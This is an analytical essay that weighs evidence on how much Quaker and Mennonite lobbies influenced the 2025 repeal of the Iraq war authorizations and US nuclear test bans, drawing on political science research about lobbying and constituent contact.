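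The first part of this is plausible. A chairman can call a hearing without winning a vote, so Boardman had to persuade only one person, and asking for a hearing is a smaller request than asking for a policy. But FCNL is the only source for the story, and its account gets a detail wrong, since Zablocki then chaired the Far East subcommittee, not the full Foreign Affairs Committee. Fulbright was already holding hearings on Vietnam and had his own reasons to turn to China. Nixon didn't go to Beijing until 1972. Boardman may well have helped put China on the agenda, but there is too little evidence to give him much credit for détente.

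### Constituents

Few church lobbyists can hold 200 meetings on a single issue. Staff at the Mennonite office estimated that they spent 70 percent of their time educating church members and helping them speak to the government, and only 5 to 15 percent talking directly with officials. According to Eshleman, 94 percent of religious groups report contacting officials directly, but most of their lobbyists lack the close personal relationships that make such contact effective.

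The two figures understate the office's contact with Congress. The 70 percent covered the newsletter, voting records and seminars, but also arranging for members to visit Congress and for relief workers back from abroad to testify. Through those visits and testimony, the office still reached officials indirectly. Both percentages are staff estimates rather than time records.

FCNL organized its volunteers into Advocacy Teams in 2015. By 2021 there were 125 teams with more than 1,500 people in 44 states and the District of Columbia, according to Friends Journal. FCNL's trainers travelled to Quaker meeting houses and taught volunteers to memorize talking points and connect them to their own lives. Sarah Stone, a former manager of the teams, remembers veterans breaking down as they spoke about post-traumatic stress. During the campaign the teams sent thousands of emails, made hundreds of phone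 calls and visits, and wrote hundreds of letters to local media. At FCNL's lobby weekends in Washington, young people likewise train first and then visit their own legislators.

Constituents can get a hearing from members who have no interest in a Quaker lobbyist. But the volunteers may not live where the undecided members are. Even if no two teams shared a district, 125 teams would leave more than two thirds of House districts without one. Teams are better placed to reach senators, since a team anywhere in a state can lobby both.

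### Coalitions

The Mennonite office was supposed to join coalitions "rarely and slowly", according to guidelines from 1977. But in practice it worked regularly with other church offices, because its staff was too small to follow Congress alone.

FCNL went much further and sought allies on the right. The signatories of the 2019 letter ranged from the antiwar group CODEPINK to the libertarian Campaign for Liberty, and the conservative Heritage Foundation endorsed the repeal separately. Win Without War's *Transpartisan Coalition of 25 Orgs to Congress* (2021) contains a February 2021 letter signed by FCNL, the American Civil Liberties Union and Pax Christi alongside FreedomWorks, the R Street Institute and Concerned Veterans for America, a conservative veterans' group.

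The partners could also work separately. Concerned Veterans for America's *CVA leads coalition in support of Kaine-Young AUMF repeal measure* describes a letter to Congress that only four groups signed, all from the right or from the campaign for a more restrained foreign policy. Such a letter was probably more useful to a Republican office than one that Quakers had signed.

### Keeping the win

In 2019 the repeal passed the House but was left out of the final bill, so in 2025 its supporters kept working after both houses had voted. The office of Rep. Barrett, a Michigan Republican, released a letter asking the leaders of the armed services committees to keep the provision and giving its section number in each version of the bill. Coalition partners also pressed the White House when it looked as if negotiators might trade the repeal away. In his first term, Trump had threatened to veto a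 repeal. On 9 December 2025 the White House praised the bill for ending the two authorizations, and FCNL says it became confident of the outcome after that statement.

A lobby's work after a win depends on the kind of law it has won. A spending ban in an appropriations act normally lapses with the act, so its supporters have to win it again every year, while a repeal stays in force unless Congress passes a new authorization. Even after a repeal, presidents may find another legal basis for what they want to do. Trump's first administration cited the now repealed 2002 authorization to justify killing the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in 2020, and that argument can no longer be used. But in late 2025, resolutions to stop strikes on alleged drug boats and to prevent an attack on Venezuela failed in both houses. FCNL's coalition met again in January 2026, and the 2001 authorization, which matters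 far more than the 2002 one, is still in force.

### Help for legislators who already agree

Political scientists have long noticed that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) proposes that lobbyists usually give these legislators information, political intelligence and labour, to help them do more of what they already wanted to do. The paper proposes that lobbying is usually not a trade of campaign money for votes or an attempt to change minds, either of which would make the focus on allies hard to explain.

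The model treats a legislator's office like a household with a limited budget. Suppose an office has 100 hours of staff time to divide between war powers and farming. A lobbyist who drafts an amendment and finds out which colleagues are wavering might save it 20 hours, but only on war powers. This relaxes the legislator's budget constraint without changing the legislator's preferences, so a supporter of the repeal can do more for it without neglecting farmers, while an opponent has no use for the help.

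Hall and Deardorff support this partly by showing that the alternatives fit the evidence poorly. One careful study of farm groups implied that the groups bought votes with extra contributions of only $180 in 1985 and $130 in 1990, which is implausibly little for a vote in Congress. The vote-buying theory also cannot explain why legislators regularly meet, and even seek out, groups with no campaign funds and few members to mobilize. The subsidy theory is still influential. Serlin and You (2026), writing about trade policy, find that much of the evidence contradicts the model of lobbying as an exchange of favours, and take up the subsidy theory as the alternative.

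The subsidy theory is encouraging for the peace churches, because facts, drafting and institutional memory are what they have to offer. It fits FCNL's work with Lee and Kaine well. It doesn't directly explain how 19 Republican votes became 49, because a subsidy doesn't change legislators' minds. Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes try to persuade, though they think the conditions for it are uncommon. Alternatively, FCNL may have helped its allies, who then persuaded their colleagues. Roy, for example, could talk to Republicans in a way that FCNL couldn't. The theory also implies that a small lobby can do very little in a Congress where it has no allies.

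### Money and access

The political scientist Frank Baumgartner and several colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for their book *Lobbying and Policy Change*. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, they found that neither lobbying budgets nor campaign contributions predicted which side would win. The researchers were wary of concluding that money is useless, because rich groups on opposite sides may cancel each other out, and rich and poor groups often belong to the same alliance, so a poor group can win alongside a rich one. Policy stayed the same on most of the 98 issues, which gives an advantage to a lobby that can wait ten years. The Iraq repeal took about that long after the coalition formed, even though the House had a majority for it by 2019.

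Money does seem to buy better meetings. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment with CREDO Action, a liberal group that wanted the House to pass a bill banning a chemical. In the summer of 2013, CREDO emailed the offices of 191 representatives from one party who hadn't yet cosponsored the bill, asking each office to meet about a dozen local CREDO members. Everyone CREDO had recruited had given money to political campaigns, but it told only a randomly chosen third of the offices this. The emails to the other offices described the visitors as "local constituents".

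| Most senior person the group met | Described as constituents (127 offices) | Described as donors (64 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Legislative assistant, district director or above | 30.7% | 37.5% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The gap at the senior levels is large and unlikely to be chance, although it comes from few offices. Eight offices in the donor group offered a meeting with the member or a chief of staff, compared with three in the constituent group. At the junior levels the two groups did about equally well. So a group with no donors can still get meetings, but usually with a legislative assistant or someone from the district office. Legislative assistants are still useful to meet, because they work on policy and often advise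 the member on how to vote. CREDO also sent each office only two emails, so an FCNL lobbyist whom the staff have known for ten years should get better access.

The experiment measured access and not influence. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill while it ran, in equal proportions from the two groups.

### Whether constituents or lobbyists change votes

The most optimistic results concern constituents. In New Hampshire, supporters of a bill for smoke-free workplaces emailed a randomly chosen group of state legislators, sending each about three emails. Bergan, who ran the study, recalls in *Seeking Policy Impact?* (2023) that these legislators were about 20 percentage points more likely than the others to back the bill on critical votes.

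Daniel Bergan and Rick Cole then tested phone calls in Michigan, where a coalition wanted a law against bullying in schools. A consulting firm phoned voters, described the bill and connected those who agreed to help directly to their own legislator. The researchers aimed for 22, 33 or 65 calls to each legislator in the experimental groups and none to the rest. Bergan (2015) reports in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* that the calls raised a legislator's chance of voting for the bill by 11 to 12 percentage points. More calls did not increase the effect, and it did not differ between Republicans and Democrats or between safe and competitive seats.

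Lobbyists did much worse in four experiments reported in *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023). The one most relevant to a church lobby took place in a southern state in 2016. A disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues briefed randomly chosen legislators face to face on four of 16 bills. Legislators cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills he was assigned to explain to them, compared with 16.3 percent in the control group. In the other three experiments, in a northern state, a college's lobbyist and later the head of a trade association sent legislators information on higher education funding and asked them to tweet their support. The information made no difference. At most 3.4 percent of any group tweeted, and nobody in either group did so in the last experiment.

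In the southern experiment, a legislative staffer gave the same briefings to other legislators, who cosponsored 26.7 percent of the bills. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust information from their own staff more than from lobbyists. They may be right, and an earlier experiment with the same staffer found a clear effect, but in this one the staffer happened to draw more of the popular bills. Adjusting for this leaves a gain of 4 percentage points with a standard error of 3.1, which could easily be chance. The adjusted estimate for the veteran was a loss of 1.2 points with a standard error of 2.1, so the data are compatible with a true gain of nearly 3 points, which would be useful to a lobby in a close vote.

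These results are consistent with the subsidy theory. All four experiments began after legislators had drafted the bills, and they tested whether information could win over legislators in general. Hall and Deardorff would expect a lobbyist to be most useful earlier, to the few members who are writing a measure and looking for support. However, the experiments count against the idea that a well-informed lobbyist can win votes by going from office to office.

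Camp and colleagues report two other studies of state legislatures. In one, by Alan Yan, a phone call from an interest group's employee did not influence legislators, but there was some sign that calls from constituents did. In the other, by Christian Grose and colleagues, lobbyists won support by taking a legislator's aide to dinner, but not by meeting the aide in the capitol building. Congressional ethics rules generally stop registered lobbyists from buying such a dinner, so the second result is of little use to FCNL.

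Constituents may influence legislators partly by telling them what voters think. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals and gave half the legislators the results for their own districts. According to an abstract printed by Washington Monthly, those legislators became much more likely to vote in line with local opinion. Such information helps a peace lobby only where the district agrees with it. The Mennonite office, for example, might not have wanted Republican congressmen to see a poll of their Mennonite constituents, who may have disagreed with the office.

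### From state legislatures to Congress

A New Hampshire legislator represents about 3,000 people, and three emails may be most of what they hear about a bill. But members of Congress were already getting 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* argues that software now lets a group generate 10,000 emails for about the same cost as 100, so a full inbox no longer shows that many voters care.

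Smoke-free workplaces and school bullying were also fairly low-profile issues. Bergan warns that the effects would presumably be smaller on well-publicized issues that already divide the parties, as many votes on war and weapons do. The effort to repeal the 2002 law was an exception for most of the time it lasted. The public had largely forgotten the law, and both parties had members who disliked it, so repeal resembled the Michigan bill more than a vote on a new missile would.

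*Writing Your Representatives* estimates what the state experiments imply for Congress. It deliberately assumes smaller effects than Bergan found, scales them by population and, because Congress gets more attention, doubles the number of messages needed. It estimates that changing the result of a vote takes about 17,000 messages in Michigan's legislature and 2.2 million in Congress. The range for Congress is 810,000 to 17 million, and even that assumes state results carry over at all. If FCNL's volunteers had sent 10,000 emails, their chance of changing an outcome would be about half a percent under this model.

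If the estimate is roughly right, the emails were the least important thing the teams did. Personal visits should count for more. In a 2011 survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, senior congressional staff ranked constituent visits above individual letters, and individual letters above form letters. They also rated constituents above lobbyists, but staff have a strong incentive to say so.

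Some evidence also suggests that preparation helps. Bergan and two colleagues showed local officials an email about the minimum wage from an imaginary constituent. The officials thought less of the writer when they disagreed with the email, but they were more likely to think the writer understood the issue if the email cited a study. The experiment didn't test whether the officials changed their minds. FCNL's trainers combine facts with personal stories, which seems sensible, though nobody has tested experimentally whether it works in Congress.

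Research on Congress is harder partly because interest groups must disclose which bills they lobbied on, but not whether they were for or against them. Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, used data from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin that show which side each group took on a proposal.

### Four tests for claims of credit

To judge a lobby's claim of credit for a decision, it helps to ask whether the lobby was active beforehand, whether it reached members whose votes mattered, whether independent witnesses credit it, and whether rival groups claim the same win.

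FCNL had worked on the Iraq repeal for years before the House first voted for it in 2019, so it was active early enough to have influenced the result. A permanent office passes this test easily because it is active on most issues, but the test does identify groups that joined only after the win.

It is less clear whether FCNL reached the members who decided the matter. It worked closely with the sponsors, and its teams made hundreds of visits and calls, but its published accounts don't name an undecided legislator who changed sides after being contacted. The final votes make this harder to establish. In 2025 the House amendment needed three Republican votes and got 49. The Senate approved its amendment by unanimous consent, which any one senator could have blocked, but it's hard to show that any particular lobby kept senators from objecting.

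The testimony for FCNL's influence on the 2021 vote is fairly good. On the House floor, Barbara Lee named FCNL first among the groups that had helped, and she later called it "one of the most well-organized and strategic advocacy teams in Washington". Lee was an ally of FCNL, but she was also an ally of many other groups. Religion News Service's *In military authorization vote, Quakers claim a victory* (2021) says that many organizations played a part, but that few had worked on the repeal "longer or more doggedly". The evidence is thinner for the repeal that became law. Roll Call's history of the repeal doesn't mention any lobby, and a statement from Rep. Gregory Meeks's office credits Lee. FCNL reports that its coalition publicly recognized its leadership in January 2026, but this is FCNL's own account.

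Others also claim credit for the repeal. Concerned Veterans for America described itself as leading a coalition for the Kaine and Young measure. *Rep. Roy Celebrates the Repeal of the 1991, 2002 Authorizations* (Office of Rep. Chip Roy, 2025) stresses Roy's part in the negotiations. FCNL (2025) shared the credit with "the broader peace movement". These claims can all be partly true. The veterans' group and Roy were probably more persuasive with Republicans, and FCNL did more than most to keep the issue alive and the coalition together through six years of failed attempts. It's quite possible that without FCNL the repeal would have passed later or not at all. But the White House also dropped its opposition between 2020 and 2025, and the available accounts don't show that the Quakers had much influence on that change.

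## Nuclear test bans, from 1957 to the threat of renewed testing

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons above ground in 1963 and underground in 1992. Quakers helped start the public campaign that came before the first halt, and FCNL worked on disarmament throughout the period. But it's harder to show that a church lobby helped bring about either halt than to show FCNL's part in the Iraq repeal.

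### Fallout and the founding of SANE

In the 1950s the nuclear powers tested most of their weapons in the open air, and the explosions spread radioactive particles, called fallout, across much of the world. The fallout contained strontium-90, which settled on pasture, passed into cows' milk and lodged in children's bones and teeth. Some American parents were worried enough to send their children's baby teeth for testing, according to *The Power of Women Strike for Peace* (Robinson, 2021). Fallout gave people who had no interest in pacifism a reason to oppose nuclear tests.

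One of the first to act on this was Lawrence Scott, a Baptist minister who had become a Quaker in 1948 and ran peace education for AFSC's Chicago region. In the spring of 1957 he cut his AFSC job to half-time so he could also coordinate Peacemakers, a pacifist group, where he began organizing action against testing. Two organizations grew out of this effort, according to the guide to the *Lawrence Scott Papers* in the Swarthmore College Peace Collection. One was Nonviolent Action Against Nuclear Weapons, which carried out civil disobedience in Nevada that August and organized the protest voyage of a small boat, the Golden Rule. The other was the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE).

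Scott's name is missing from some accounts of SANE's founding. History News Network's *An Anniversary to Celebrate If You Oppose War* (2007) begins with an invitation from Norman Cousins, editor of the Saturday Review, and Clarence Pickett, the retired head of AFSC, which brought 27 prominent Americans together in New York on 21 June 1957. There had been earlier meetings, since Swarthmore College Peace Collection's *SANE, Inc. Records* include papers of an "initiating committee" from 13 May. On 15 November, SANE ran an advertisement in the New York Times, signed by 48 well-known people, calling on all countries to stop nuclear testing immediately. By the following summer, SANE had 130 chapters and about 25,000 members, making it the largest peace group in the country.

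In its online history, AFSC calls SANE "co-founded by AFSC", but in a caption on the same page it says only that its concern about nuclear weapons helped lead to SANE's formation. The caption is closer to the truth, because Pickett no longer ran AFSC and Scott did the work in the half of the week that belonged to Peacemakers. AFSC people remained involved: Pickett was co-chairman with Cousins, and AFSC's New York secretary, Robert Gilmore, was on the board. But SANE was a secular organization that worked through newspaper advertisements, rallies and local chapters, so even if AFSC's role is read generously, SANE is little evidence of what a church can achieve by lobbying Congress.

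In October 1958 the American, British and Soviet governments agreed to stop testing while they negotiated a treaty. History News Network attributes this to public pressure. President Eisenhower also supported the negotiations and had proposed technical talks on how to verify a ban. The three governments came close to agreement in 1960, but lost the chance when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. The Soviet Union resumed testing in the late summer of 1961, and the United States soon followed.

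### FCNL and the arms control agency

In these years FCNL supported the creation of a federal Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA). During the 1960 campaign, John F. Kennedy had charged that the government had fewer than 100 people studying disarmament, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *25 years in arms control's bureaucratic trenches* (1986). Congress created ACDA at his administration's request on 26 September 1961.

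The catalogue of FCNL's papers in TriCollege Libraries' *Box DG 047* gives a fair idea of what the lobby did before that vote. One file holds correspondence on senators' and representatives' views of the proposed agency, which looks like the beginning of a vote count. Raymond Wilson, then in his last full year as head of FCNL, asked for a meeting with John McCloy, who was advising Kennedy on what the agency should be. Wilson also passed on a suggestion that the agency be able to give grants to universities, labour unions and others for pilot projects in peacemaking, and Myer Feldman, a White House aide, wrote back to thank him. Another letter, to the disarmament official Edmund Gullion, described what various churches were doing on the subject. Wilson also sent congratulations to Betty Gretz when she joined McCloy's staff.

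FCNL lobbied competently, early enough and with the right people. But catalogue entries can't show that anybody acted on the letters, and the White House's note of thanks may have been only a courtesy. The agency also had much more powerful supporters. Hubert Humphrey, who chaired the Senate's disarmament subcommittee, introduced the bill, and Eleanor Roosevelt urged readers to support it in her newspaper column of 28 August (reprinted in the Eleanor Roosevelt Papers, 1961). The agency did have opponents. Robert Lovett, a former defence secretary, warned Congress that it might become known as "a sort of bureau of beatniks" (quoted in Krepon, *ACDA*). Letters from churchgoers in a senator's home state might have been of some use against that sort of ridicule.

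The best evidence that FCNL's help mattered comes from 1965. A photograph published by FCNL (2016) shows President Johnson handing a pen to Edward Snyder, Wilson's successor, after signing a law that extended the agency's life. Presidents give these pens to people they want to thank for a bill, often to many at once. The White House evidently counted FCNL among the agency's supporters. The agency probably wouldn't have failed without FCNL, since it began as a president's campaign promise.

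James Goodby, who worked on the test ban negotiations at the agency from 1961 to 1963, gives it much of the credit for the treaty. In *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*, he judges it likely that without the agency the key decisions would have slipped to Kennedy's second term, which never came. If that's right, anyone who helped to create the agency deserves a small share of the credit. But it's uncertain how much FCNL helped to create the agency and how much the agency contributed to the treaty, and Goodby is writing about a former employer.

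### Who persuaded Kennedy

The main technical obstacle to a complete ban was that seismographs of the time couldn't reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States and Britain wanted inspections on Soviet territory to settle doubtful cases, and the Soviet Union refused. On 27 August 1962 the two Western governments therefore put forward two draft treaties. One banned all tests, and the other, which ACDA had written, banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other sensors could detect them.

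Two months later the Cuban missile crisis brought both sides close to war. Many historians think the crisis renewed Khrushchev's interest in a ban. In June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would hold no more atmospheric tests as long as others did the same, and in July Khrushchev publicly endorsed the limited version. The Senate approved the Limited Test Ban Treaty in September by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than it needed. Goodby attributes the result to Kennedy's own interest, steady pressure from the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, and the work of ACDA.

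Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, remembered it differently. He said the credit for persuading Kennedy belonged "not to the arms controllers inside government" but to Women Strike for Peace, SANE and the chemist Linus Pauling, who had campaigned against fallout for years. Women Strike for Peace had begun on 1 November 1961 with a one-day strike in 60 cities. The usual figure of 50,000 strikers comes from the organizers, and the movement's historian, Amy Swerdlow, couldn't confirm it. Its members marched, picketed, campaigned about contaminated milk and kept up what Swerdlow called "an uninterrupted stream of visits" to members of Congress and officials. In 1962 they sent 50 women to the disarmament talks in Geneva. When the House Un-American Activities Committee summoned 14 of their leaders that December, other members brought their children to the hearing and handed the witnesses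 roses, and the hearing made the committee look foolish.

Wiesner's testimony is strong evidence because he was close to Kennedy and was one of the government arms controllers who might have claimed the credit themselves. But it has weaknesses. Robinson, who has herself worked with Women Strike for Peace, takes it from a March 1970 article in Science, published nearly seven years after the treaty. According to Goodby, Kennedy usually defended a test ban as a way to slow the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries and only sometimes mentioned fallout, which was the women's main subject. The two accounts are also compatible. Public pressure may have made Kennedy want a treaty, while ACDA and the British found one that the Soviet Union would sign.

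Wiesner doesn't name any church lobbies. His omission isn't conclusive, since he was talking about the president and FCNL spent much of its effort on Congress. But larger groups were lobbying Congress too. SANE published an advertisement on 2 August 1963 headed "Now it's up to the Senate...and You", according to the Swarthmore College Peace Collection. The treaty passed the Senate with 14 votes to spare, so FCNL probably didn't decide the outcome there.

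The Quakers have a better claim to influence through SANE. Pickett helped found it, and Kennedy later used Cousins as a go-between with Khrushchev. Scott had opened a Peace Action Center in Washington, which held a vigil outside the White House on most days until November 1963. He served 30 days in jail after one vigil. Nobody has shown that Kennedy took any notice of them. Quakers probably did the most about fallout by helping to start SANE, which was not a Quaker organization and could recruit people who would never have joined a pacifist church.

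### The long wait for the Senate

The 1963 treaty eliminated most of the fallout, and most of the public's interest in nuclear testing faded as a result. Women Strike for Peace shifted its focus to the Vietnam War, and the United States continued testing under the Nevada desert for another 29 years.

The movement to stop underground tests grew out of the nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s. Its best opportunity came on 6 August 1985, forty years after Hiroshima, when Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet tests and invited the United States to do the same. Within three months, SANE and the freeze campaign collected more than a million signatures for a joint halt (Cortright, 2025, *How the United States achieved its de facto nuclear test ban*). A new group, American Peace Test, brought thousands of people to the Nevada test site to risk arrest.

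In 1986 Representative Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed to end funding for any test above one kiloton. The House agreed by 234 to 155, but the Senate did not. The House passed similar measures in 1987 and 1988, with the same result. Meanwhile the Soviet military had persuaded Gorbachev to let it resume testing.

Protest in the Soviet Union also helped to end the tests. *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (von Hippel, 2019) describes how an underground explosion in Kazakhstan leaked radioactive gas in February 1989, and how public anger there forced the government to shut the site. The Soviets moved their testing to an Arctic island and held one more test, in October 1990. A year later Gorbachev declared another halt, which Boris Yeltsin continued for Russia and asked the United States to join. France also suspended its tests.

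President George H. W. Bush wanted to continue testing. His administration argued that it needed at least six tests a year to keep the weapons safe and reliable. Mike Kopetski, an Oregon Democrat who had taken part in the Nevada protests, offered an amendment to the House's defence authorization bill that would stop American tests for a year unless a former Soviet republic tested first. The House passed the amendment on 4 June 1992 by 237 to 167.

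In the Senate another Oregonian, the Republican Mark Hatfield, worked with the Democratic leader, George Mitchell. They won over James Exon of Nebraska, a more hawkish Democrat who chaired the Armed Services subcommittee on nuclear forces. Their compromise suspended testing for only nine months, then allowed up to 15 tests for safety and reliability over a little more than three years. It banned tests after 30 September 1996 unless another country held one. Sam Nunn, the Armed Services chairman and the Senate's most respected voice on the military, agreed to vote for it despite some doubts. The Senate passed it on 3 August by 68 to 26, with 51 Democrats and 17 Republicans in favour, according to the Los Angeles Times article *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate*.

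### The veto that Bush didn't use

The sponsors had attached their text to the energy and water appropriations bill, which funds the nuclear weapons laboratories as well as many dams and harbours. In late September the House accepted the Senate's version by 224 to 151, and the Senate cleared the bill by voice vote. Bush had threatened a veto but signed on 2 October. Cortright, who ran SANE in the 1980s, writes that Bush faced "a veto-proof margin in Congress".

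That is true of the Senate but not of the House.

| Vote on limiting tests | Result | Share in favour | Votes needed for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, 1986 | 234–155 | 60% | 260 |
| House, June 1992 | 237–167 | 59% | 270 |
| Senate, August 1992 | 68–26 | 72% | 63 |
| House, September 1992 | 224–151 | 60% | 250 |

Bush had a real chance of sustaining a veto. On the final House vote, the test ban's supporters were 26 short of the two thirds needed to override one. An override might still have succeeded, because members would have been voting on the whole bill, and some who opposed the test ban would have wanted to save their water projects.

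Bush seems to have given way because the bill contained $517 million for the superconducting super collider, a giant particle accelerator under construction in Texas, a state he badly needed to win in November. A senior Republican told reporters that this made a veto politically untenable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Passes Nuclear Weapons Test Ban; Bush Likely to Sign Bill*. The source was anonymous, but Physicians for Social Responsibility, an antinuclear doctors' group, gave the same reason in its review of the year (PSR 1992). The review adds that Bush signed against the advice of defence and national security advisers and promised to ask Congress in January to repeal the restrictions, but he lost the election before then.

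The bill's sponsors therefore made the decisive choice when they attached the test ban to other legislation. A stand-alone ban with the same support would probably have been vetoed and then failed to win an override in the House.

The table also shows that House support for limits changed little. It was about 60 percent both in 1986, when the Soviet Union was still a superpower, and in 1992, after it had collapsed. The 1992 measure was stricter, however, since Kopetski's allowed no tests and Markey's 1986 measure would have allowed small ones. The Senate changed much more. It had never had a majority for limits on testing before 1992, when more than two thirds of those voting were in favour. Kopetski said at the time that "the collapse of the Soviet Union" had "really forced the deciding votes".

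The campaigners of the 1980s still deserve some of the credit. They had built the House majority years before and kept the idea of a moratorium in circulation, so the sponsors had a familiar proposal ready when Russia stopped testing. The protests in Nevada probably influenced Congress less directly, though at least one future sponsor had taken part in them. The best-documented protest of 1992 came too late to affect the law. *A Step Toward a Test Ban* (Rice, 1992) reports that the Western Shoshone, who regard the test site as their land, led a demonstration of 2,000 people there nine days after Bush signed the law, and that police arrested more than 500 of them.

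### Where the church offices were in 1992

Many groups wanted credit for the new law. PSR called it a triumph. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental lobby, scored members of Congress on it in *Nuclear Weapons Testing Moratorium* (1992) and in a companion entry for the Senate vote, *Nuclear Testing Ban* (1992). History News Network says SANE's successor, now called Peace Action, "helped steer legislation through Congress". Cortright mentions "religious groups" that mobilized constituents across the country but doesn't name them.

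None of these accounts names FCNL, AFSC or the Mennonite office, but the three may still have contributed. They had followed the military budget for decades, and allied groups rarely list everyone who worked for a win when they write about it. Letters, newsletters and lobbyists' notes from the summer of 1992 would be better evidence, particularly if they showed a lobbyist trying to persuade one of the 17 Republican senators. In its history of its antinuclear work, AFSC claims a part in SANE and in campaigns against nuclear power plants but doesn't mention the 1992 law, which suggests it didn't regard the moratorium as one of its achievements.

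The church lobbies' most promising link to the moratorium is Hatfield, who led the fight for it in the Senate. He agreed with the Mennonite office on most issues and used to telephone Edward Snyder of FCNL, and few lobbies had such access to him. But Snyder had left FCNL in 1990, and Hatfield already understood nuclear weapons, having walked through Hiroshima as a young naval officer a month after the bomb. FCNL may have helped him with information or by rallying Quakers in other senators' states, the kind of help that Hall and Deardorff's subsidy theory predicts. The present evidence, though, does not justify counting the moratorium as a win for the church lobbies.

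Ray Kidder, a retired weapons scientist from the Livermore laboratory in California, was a different outsider who did have a visible influence. He wrote reports for test ban supporters in Congress that answered the laboratories' arguments about safety and reliability, which few members could have judged for themselves. A pacifist lobby could argue that testing was wrong, but it would have struggled to tell a senator whether a warhead would still work without testing.

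### How nine months became a permanent halt

The 1992 law allowed tests to resume in July 1993, and the weapons laboratories asked for all 15 that it permitted, three of them for Britain. Hazel O'Leary, Bill Clinton's energy secretary, had no background in nuclear weapons and surprised her staff by refusing to approve the tests until she understood them. She called a meeting that included the laboratory directors and a few outsiders, among them Kidder and the physicist Frank von Hippel.

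Von Hippel recalls that the wording of the Hatfield amendment now became important, because it allowed a safety test only for a specific safety feature to go into an existing warhead. The laboratories had only one such feature to propose, a less sensitive explosive for submarine missiles, and the Navy didn't want it. For a reliability test, the president had to certify that the test was vital to national security, and the laboratories didn't seem to have a specific worry about any weapon. O'Leary concluded that no tests were necessary. The secretaries of defence and state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed, but Clinton sided with her and extended the moratorium on 3 July 1993.

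The laboratories got money in return. Von Hippel remembers one director telling O'Leary that they could agree with her if they received as much money for not testing as they had for testing. The White House then guaranteed the weapons programme at least $3.6 billion a year. By 2019 the United States was spending more on the programme than it had during the Cold War, although it had cut its operational warheads by about 80 percent. Von Hippel thinks only part of that growth came from the bargain over testing. A pacifist who had lobbied for the moratorium would still have found the bargain awkward, because it helped to keep the weapons laboratories in business.

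### The Senate rejects the treaty

Clinton also opened negotiations for a worldwide ban, and on 24 September 1996 he and 65 other leaders signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48, leaving it 18 short of the 66 it needed that day.

The Senate rejected the treaty mainly because of party politics. In 1992, 17 Republican senators had voted to stop American tests. In 1999, only four of the 54 Republicans voted for the treaty. Republicans now controlled the Senate and had lost many of their moderates, including Hatfield, who had retired. They argued that the laboratories might not be able to keep warheads reliable without tests, that other countries could cheat undetected, and that a ban would do little to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Jon Kyl of Arizona, who led the opposition, had collected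 promises to vote no before the treaty's supporters realized what was happening. Trent Lott, the majority leader, then set a vote at short notice, with little time for hearings. In von Hippel's view, this gave supporters too little time to rouse the public.

In the last week before the vote, religious leaders gathered at the White House, where Elenora Giddings Ivory, director of the Presbyterian Church's Washington office, said that the treaty was too important for such a brief debate. Silverstein (1999) reported in *Not to Rush to Judgment On Test Ban Treaty* that the Presbyterians asked senators both to support the treaty and to postpone the vote. The request for a delay suggests that the treaty's supporters already expected to lose. More than a third of the Senate had apparently given their word to colleagues, and lobbyists can do little to change the vote of a senator who has done that.

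The churches might have won a few more votes if they had started a year earlier, when more senators were still uncommitted, but it's hard to see how they could have won 18. The rules were also much worse for them than in 1992, when the moratorium needed only a simple majority in each house and was attached to a bill the president needed.

### Trump's order to resume testing

The United States kept to its moratorium without ratifying the treaty, and most other countries also refrained from testing. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. According to FCNL, 187 countries have now signed the treaty. A network of 321 stations monitors for violations, so the problem of seismic detection that held up a complete ban in 1963 is now much smaller.

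On 30 October 2025 President Trump directed the military to start testing nuclear weapons again, saying that other countries were doing so. Days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said there were no plans for nuclear explosions "at this time". Vladimir Putin said that Russia would test if the United States did. In November, Cortright estimated that preparing the Nevada site could take 18 months or more. Two Nevada Democrats led the early opposition in Congress. Senator Jacky Rosen promised to do everything possible to stop a test, and Representative Dina Titus introduced the RESTRAIN Act to ban explosive testing.

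FCNL called the order "a dangerous step backward". FCNL's *Nuclear Weapons* calls on Congress to prohibit funding for tests and uphold the principles of the 1996 treaty. FCNL also wants Congress to expand compensation for people harmed by earlier tests, including Native American tribes, uranium miners and people who lived downwind. The demand for compensation gives it natural allies in western states, where some Republicans have constituents who became ill. FCNL also already has lobbyists who work on Native American issues.

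There is good reason to ask for a new law, even though Congress seemed to have settled the matter in 1992, because the ban it passed then may have lapsed. *House Joins Ban on Nuclear Tests; Collider Funds May Prevent Veto*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the American ban would lapse if any other country tested. The League of Conservation Voters described a narrower exception that applied only to former Soviet states. If the newspaper was right, India's tests in May 1998 ended the legal ban, and only the policy of successive presidents has prevented American tests since then.

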